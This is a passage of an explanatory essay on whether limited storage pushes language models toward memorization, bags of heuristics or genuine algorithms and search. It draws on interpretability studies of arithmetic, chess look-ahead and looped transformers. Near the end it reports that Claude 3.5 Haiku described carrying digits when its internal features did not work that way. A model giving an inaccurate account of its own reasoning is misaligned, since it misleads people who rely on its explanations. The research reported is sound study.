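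Sparse training keeps a fixed share of a network's weights at zero and periodically changes which ones, removing the smallest weights and adding new ones at random. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, ran 500 such experiments with up to 16 epochs. With half the weights at zero, their version of *R*\* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, so repeated text stayed useful for longer, and about 50% sparsity gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. The study compared networks with the same number of nonzero weights, so the sparse networks had little extra room to store passages. That may be why the sparse networks handled repeated text better than dense ones, while mixture-of-experts models, whose extra experts do add storage, overfitted it more.

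### How near current models are

Under the storage budget, at 2 bits per token, a network can store a whole text of up to about 1.8 unique tokens per parameter. The table compares large models with the small experimental ones. The last column divides the information in the unique text by the network's capacity, so a value below 1 means the text would fit. For the two experiments, the calculation uses each network's own loss instead of 2 bits per token.

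| Network | Unique tokens per total parameter | Text relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Median dense model of 1 to 10 billion parameters, if it read its text four times | 260 | 140 |
| Beam | 27 | 15 |
| A 2.8-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K3, if it had 15 trillion unique tokens | 5 | 3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 2.2 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Kim and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.2 |

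Small dense models are far from having spare capacity. The median one would have to train on the same text nearly 600 times to bring its unique tokens down to 1.8 per parameter while keeping its total training tokens the same. The experiments that found severe overfitting used less text per parameter than any large model in the table. Huang and colleagues saw no overfitting in up to four epochs, even at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter.

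The largest mixture-of-experts models are much closer. If the hypothetical model in the table read its text four times, the overfitting penalty would be between 0.002 and 0.03 nats, depending on which estimate of the constant is used. That is small, but the estimates come from dense networks of at most a few billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable measurement on a sparse model a thousand times larger.

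The ratio of unique tokens to parameters could keep falling. If computing budgets grew fourfold a year while the text stayed fixed, and developers divided the growth equally between larger networks and more epochs, the ratio would halve every year. Beam's 27 would fall to 1.8 in about four years. By then a developer would be making more than 20 passes over the text, well past the point where repeats help much, so they would probably spend the money on something else first. Developers who draw on more of the web are further from that ratio. To hold 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens, a network would need roughly 33 to 56 trillion parameters, 12 to 20 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

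Averages over a whole training set can hide spare capacity for part of it. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, filtering one large web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. For a corpus of that size, the best networks they found had 20 to 60 times the 7 million parameters that would be compute-optimal, enough to store the text outright or nearly so. The same problem arises in a general model when its developer repeats a small collection inside a much larger mixture. At 2 bits per token, the Basque text would contain about 200 million bits, or 0.7% of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the text is repeated often enough, the model can memorize it while remaining far too small to memorize the rest of its training data. Specialized mathematics and code can also be scarce, although careful reuse can make up for much of the shortage.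 Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better than ordinary training on all 73 billion.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks may come closest of all. The scaling laws above don't cover it, so the case rests on arithmetic. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 problems with short answers, each taking 20 bits to specify. Telling the problems apart takes another 17 bits each, so a complete table of answers needs 3.7 million bits, which about a million parameters could hold. Any modern language model has room for that, and if it attempts every problem many times, memorizing becomes possible in practice. The model may still not memorize the answers, because a pretrained network often has some ability to solve such problems already, and strengthening that ability can earn the reward sooner than learning 100,000 separate answers.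 The table would also be much larger for long programs and proofs, which take far more bits to store, and a developer who can generate new problems automatically can make it as large as they like.

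## Whether the compression produces reusable algorithms

Most language models are too small to store their training text, so what they learn must lower the loss enough to justify the parameters it uses. A reusable algorithm can justify many parameters because it is useful so often. But facts, stock phrases and narrow rules compete for the same parameters, and a shortage of parameters doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the algorithm.

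### One procedure against many rules

Suppose a task has 10,000 kinds of case, and the training text contains a million cases. Getting one right saves 5 bits of loss, so the network can save up to 5 million bits in total. It can learn a narrow rule for any single kind, which takes 100 bits of storage, or a general procedure for every kind, which takes 50,000 bits. Either way, it uses storage that would have reduced loss on the rest of the text. Suppose each bit of storage would save 28 bits of loss there, which is the rough figure that the scaling laws gave for Llama 3 8B.

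If all the kinds are equally common, a rule saves 500 bits of loss for 100 bits of storage, or 5 bits of loss per bit stored. That is far below the threshold of 28, so no rule is worth storing. The procedure saves 100 bits of loss per bit stored, so it is clearly worth storing. The table adds two cases in which some kinds are much more common than others. Its last two columns show the savings minus what the same storage would have saved elsewhere.

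| How common the kinds are | Rules worth storing | Cases those rules cover | Net saving from the rules | Net saving from the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 0 | 0% | 0 | 3.6 million bits |
| Kind number *r* is 1/*r* as common as the first | 182 | 59% | 2.4 million bits | 3.6 million bits |
| Kind number *r* is 1/*r*² as common as the first | 32 | 98% | 4.8 million bits | 3.6 million bits |

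With a steep enough skew, 32 rules do nearly all the work and the procedure isn't worth its price.

A worse shortage of parameters doesn't reliably help the procedure either. In the middle row, suppose each bit of storage used elsewhere saves 60 bits instead of 28. The network then does best with only 85 rules, which save a net 2.06 million bits, compared with 2 million for the procedure. A network can drop its least useful rules one at a time as space gets tighter, but storing half of a procedure may save no bits.

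The order of learning also matters. Suppose the rate is 50 and the network already holds the 102 rules worth storing at that rate. Adding the procedure would save another 2.3 million bits, or 47 for each bit it takes up, which is below the rate. Replacing the rules with the procedure would still be better overall, but gradient descent moves in small steps and could easily stay with the rules.

The procedure would also handle kinds of cases that never appear in the training text, but this ability doesn't lower the training loss, so training doesn't select for it.

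### Machinery that serves many inputs

The example doesn't show which outcome is common in real networks, so researchers have to look inside them to find out. One of the earliest general mechanisms they found in language models is the induction head. This is a unit in an attention layer that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Ada Quimby" once, the next "Ada" makes "Quimby" likely. The same mechanism works for any pair of words, so the weights needn't contain anything about Quimby. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads are the main source of models' ability to learn from the text they are given.

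In a much larger study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute for its neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features led to a given output. They then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

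Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. But they had to push the new features to six times their normal strength, and only 10 of the 27 features were important enough to appear in all three traced circuits.

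The model also reuses its arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the answer on one path and works out the last digit on another, using a feature that in effect stores the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year in an academic citation for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A full table of two-digit sums would hold 10,000 answers of up to 7.6 bits each, or about 76,000 bits, while a table of last digits needs only 100 answers of 3.3 bits each, or about 330 bits. This saving fits the argument from compression, although the compact part is itself a small lookup table.

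The evidence is limited because the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose to publish cases where it had worked. Even in those cases, the model can have a shortcut alongside the general route. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

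Comparisons so far suggest that larger models share more of what they learn than smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of parameters forced networks to share. Lindsey and colleagues measured how many of the same features were active on a paragraph and its translation, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on training documents that are more abstractly related to what they write. The larger models may have had better training, so these results don't rule out scarcity as a cause. But they count against the idea that adding parameters makes a network go back to memorizing.

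### Two accounts of the same sums

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number as a point on several circles at once, plus a position along a line, together forming a shape they call a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the first records whether the number is even and the third records its last digit. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and adding them gives 15, which is the same position as 5, the last digit of the sum. Nanda and colleagues found a similar method in their small network trained on modular addition, but these models were trained on general text.

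Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then overwriting the model's internal activity for that number. Substituting the activity from the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Substituting an idealized helix described by nine quantities raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions raised it by 6.13.

They couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix also explained less than the general-purpose compression did on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

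Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined two of the same models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for basic arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. They plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem and looked for a recognizable pattern. For example, one neuron that was active on 226 − 68 responded whenever the answer was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the score of every answer in that range. An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind.

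Switching off all the neurons that shared a pattern cut accuracy on problems fitting that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model lost only part of its accuracy because each problem fits several patterns, and the neurons for the other patterns still contributed to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules whose small contributions add up. In Pythia-6.9B, they found that these rules developed gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one.

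The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as a heuristic, as in one paper, or as reading a circle of period 2, as in the other. If enough neurons narrow the answer down by size and others by last digit, together they pick out a single number. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 this way. Whether to call this an algorithm depends on how reliable and general an algorithm must be. Unlike a table of memorized answers, the method can handle sums the model has never seen, but it makes mistakes that the school method for adding would not. When the models got a problem wrong, they had rules that applied, but those rules gave the right answer too little support.

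A bag of heuristics isn't obviously compact. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found important for addition in Llama 3 8B have at least 26 million weights, which could store about 90 million bits. A complete table of the roughly 500,000 sums whose answers are at most 1,000 would need about 5 million bits. The neurons are surely used for other tasks too, so the comparison doesn't show that the network wastes capacity, but it also doesn't support the idea that the network found the shortest description of addition.

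Researchers have been more cautious about such labels in 2026. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully carrying out the correct rule. The paper explains models' comparisons of measurements as a weighted combination of such cues, but warns that this explanation does not uniquely identify the internal mechanism.

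Some people in AI safety extend this picture to everything a language model does. They think a model is a giant lookup table whose entries are short circuits, packed into the same weights by superposition, and that each pass through the network selects a few circuits and chains them together. This would explain why models can be very capable without behaving like single-minded optimizers. It might also explain why they often try one strategy after another instead of using what went wrong to build a new plan.

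Storage capacity limits the size of this table. A trillion-parameter network holds about 3.6 trillion bits, so if an average circuit took 1,000 bits, the network could hold at most 3.6 billion circuits. Circuits that share parts would raise this limit, but they would also make the network less like a table. A short circuit can also be completely general. The one Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition fits into a single layer and handles every pair of numbers. A long enough chain of short circuits, each triggered by the output of the last, could behave much like a search.

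### Tracing reasoning back to the training text

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues also looked for evidence in the training data, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They took two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining text. For each document, they estimated how much giving it slightly more weight in training would change the probability of a given answer. They did this for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

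Mathematical questions of the same type mostly depended on the same documents, which often demonstrated a method in formulas or code, whereas different factual questions depended on largely different documents. Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger. They almost never found the answers to mathematical questions among those documents, even when the answers appeared elsewhere in the sample.

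Ruis and colleagues found that training documents had similar influence on different problems only when the problems were of the same type. We would expect this if the models had learned one procedure per type of problem. It is also compatible with a bag of rules, since a document about slopes could strengthen many small rules that all slope problems use. Their estimates of influence also rely on several approximations, such as ignoring the weights in attention layers.

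Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the same division in the weights. They split some of the weight matrices of OLMo 2 7B into components and estimated how sharply the loss would curve if each one changed, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Components that many passages rely on have high average curvature, while those that matter a great deal to only a few passages look almost flat on average. They then deleted the flattest components from three layers.

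The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterward. The table shows how much of its original performance it kept on other tasks.

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Questions whose answer is in a supplied text | 93 to 99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
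| Reciting memorized text | 3 to 16% |

On a problem asking for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as before, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. The edit harmed the model's recall of common facts much less than its recall of rare ones.

The weights for recitation and for general reasoning are therefore at least partly separate, and arithmetic depends on the narrowly used ones. This agrees with the bag of heuristics, but a general circuit for addition could produce the same result. The method measures how often the training text uses a component, and arithmetic is a small part of ordinary text, so even a perfectly general circuit would look nearly flat on average. Deleting it would do the same damage. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their model might contain such a circuit. The edit also raised the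 loss on ordinary text by about 0.26 bits per token, so it removed more than recitation.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract data generated by simple procedures. This first stage would add little if ordinary pretraining taught the same skills by itself. So a network under pressure to compress may still miss procedures that it has room for, because the text doesn't lead gradient descent to them.

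### Look-ahead in a chess network

None of these mechanisms performs a search. The best evidence for something like search in a network not built for research comes from chess, the example used in the 2019 forum debate. Like AlphaZero, the engine Leela Chess Zero combines a network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 109 million parameters and picks a move in one pass.

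"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, information about the player's second move should affect its choice of the first.

The chess network looked ahead to the second move. It keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. When Jenner and colleagues corrupted the activity on the square where the second move would end, the odds the network gave the right first move typically fell by enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Corrupting most other squares had much less effect. The researchers also found a single attention head that carries information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. Setting one number in that head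 to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity identified the second move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues don't call this search, because they tested only whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies widely with the position. That comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but none of these researchers has identified an explicit objective by which the network scores the lines.

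Chess also favors look-ahead more than most tasks do, and the network learned to imitate moves that an earlier engine chose by tree search.

The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the same network's preferred move after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 others. In the failed puzzles, the look-ahead worked normally, but later layers overrode it in favor of safer play, often rejecting a sacrifice that would have won. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles.

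A network can thus learn a procedure and still follow a habit instead. Training favors whatever mixture of the two does best on average, and a preference for safe moves works well in most chess positions.

### A loop has to be stored again for every step

The argument from compression relies on search having a short description, as it does in a computer program, where a programmer writes the loop once and the computer runs it as often as necessary. An ordinary transformer has no such loop within one pass. Each token goes through the layers once, and every layer has its own weights. If one round of a search takes two layers, ten rounds take twenty, so gradient descent has to learn the same round ten separate times, and the ten copies take ten times the storage of one. The transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, which doesn't help when each step needs the result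 of the one before.

Jenner and colleagues counted 22 attention heads in the chess network that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers. Together they make up more than a fifth of the network's heads. Some of them probably have different jobs, but the network has evidently learned the knight's move many times over.

Limited storage can therefore work against search. A small network has fewer weights to store repeated rounds of search and fewer layers to run them in. A table of common answers, or a set of rules that all act at once, suits it better. Search would save storage only if a few rounds covered so many cases that repeating the weights was still worthwhile.

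Some designs remove the obstacle by running the same layers more than once. Hyperloop, by Zeitoun and colleagues, runs its first and last layers once and its middle layers three times. Their smallest model has the weights of 8 layers but runs each token through 16. Hyperloop also keeps several parallel streams of activity between loops, which adds very few parameters. The table compares it with ordinary transformers of the same effective depth.

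| Training tokens | Ordinary transformer: parameters | Perplexity | Hyperloop: parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 billion | 238 million | 14.65 | 136 million | 14.40 |
| 50 billion | 991 million | 10.19 | 580 million | 9.65 |
| 100 billion | 2,018 million | 8.60 | 991 million | 8.49 |
| 100 billion | 238 million | 12.15 | 136 million | 12.19 |

Networks of these sizes can do without 40 to 50% of their weights if they reuse the rest. Much of what ordinary networks store in separate layers must therefore be similar enough to share, but ordinary training doesn't merge it because the layers can't share weights.

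In the last row, the small models trained on eight times as much text and Hyperloop lost its lead, apparently because distinct weights become more valuable with more text per parameter. Reusing a smaller block more often also hurt performance. With two middle layers run six times instead of four run three times, the smallest model had 110 million parameters and a perplexity of 15.06. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates the value of one extra pass at 0.46, measured in equivalent unique parameters, so repeated processing replaces only part of what new weights would add.

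A looped network can store a ten-round search in the parameters needed for one round. If pressure to compress produces search within a single pass, it should do so first in these networks. The evidence so far is indirect. Zeitoun and colleagues cite studies in which looped models did better on some reasoning tasks than their perplexity would suggest, and one in which looped models trained on artificial multi-step problems solved problems with more steps than any in training. Neither result shows that a network compares options against an objective.

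### Moving the search into the text

Ordinary models already reuse their layers in a loop when they write text. A model runs all its layers to produce one token, adds the token to its input, and runs the same layers again. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 32,000 layers of processing with one set of weights. The model can propose an answer, check it, write that it fails, and try another, using the text as a record of what it has tried.

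When a model can write out its reasoning, its weights need to hold the separate steps, such as suggesting a next move or spotting a contradiction, and some tendency to go back after a failure. A bag of heuristics may be good enough for each step. There is then little pressure on a network short of parameters to learn a full search within a single pass, since it can get much of the benefit by writing more.

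The text can carry less information than a looped network's internal state. One token carries at most about 17 bits, although later passes can also use some of the model's internal activity on earlier tokens.

Search in the text is easier to observe than search in the weights because people can read it, but the text may not describe the computation that produced it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but its internal features had not worked that way. A model that wrote those steps out before answering would actually be using the school method, and its weights would supply only the single-digit sums.
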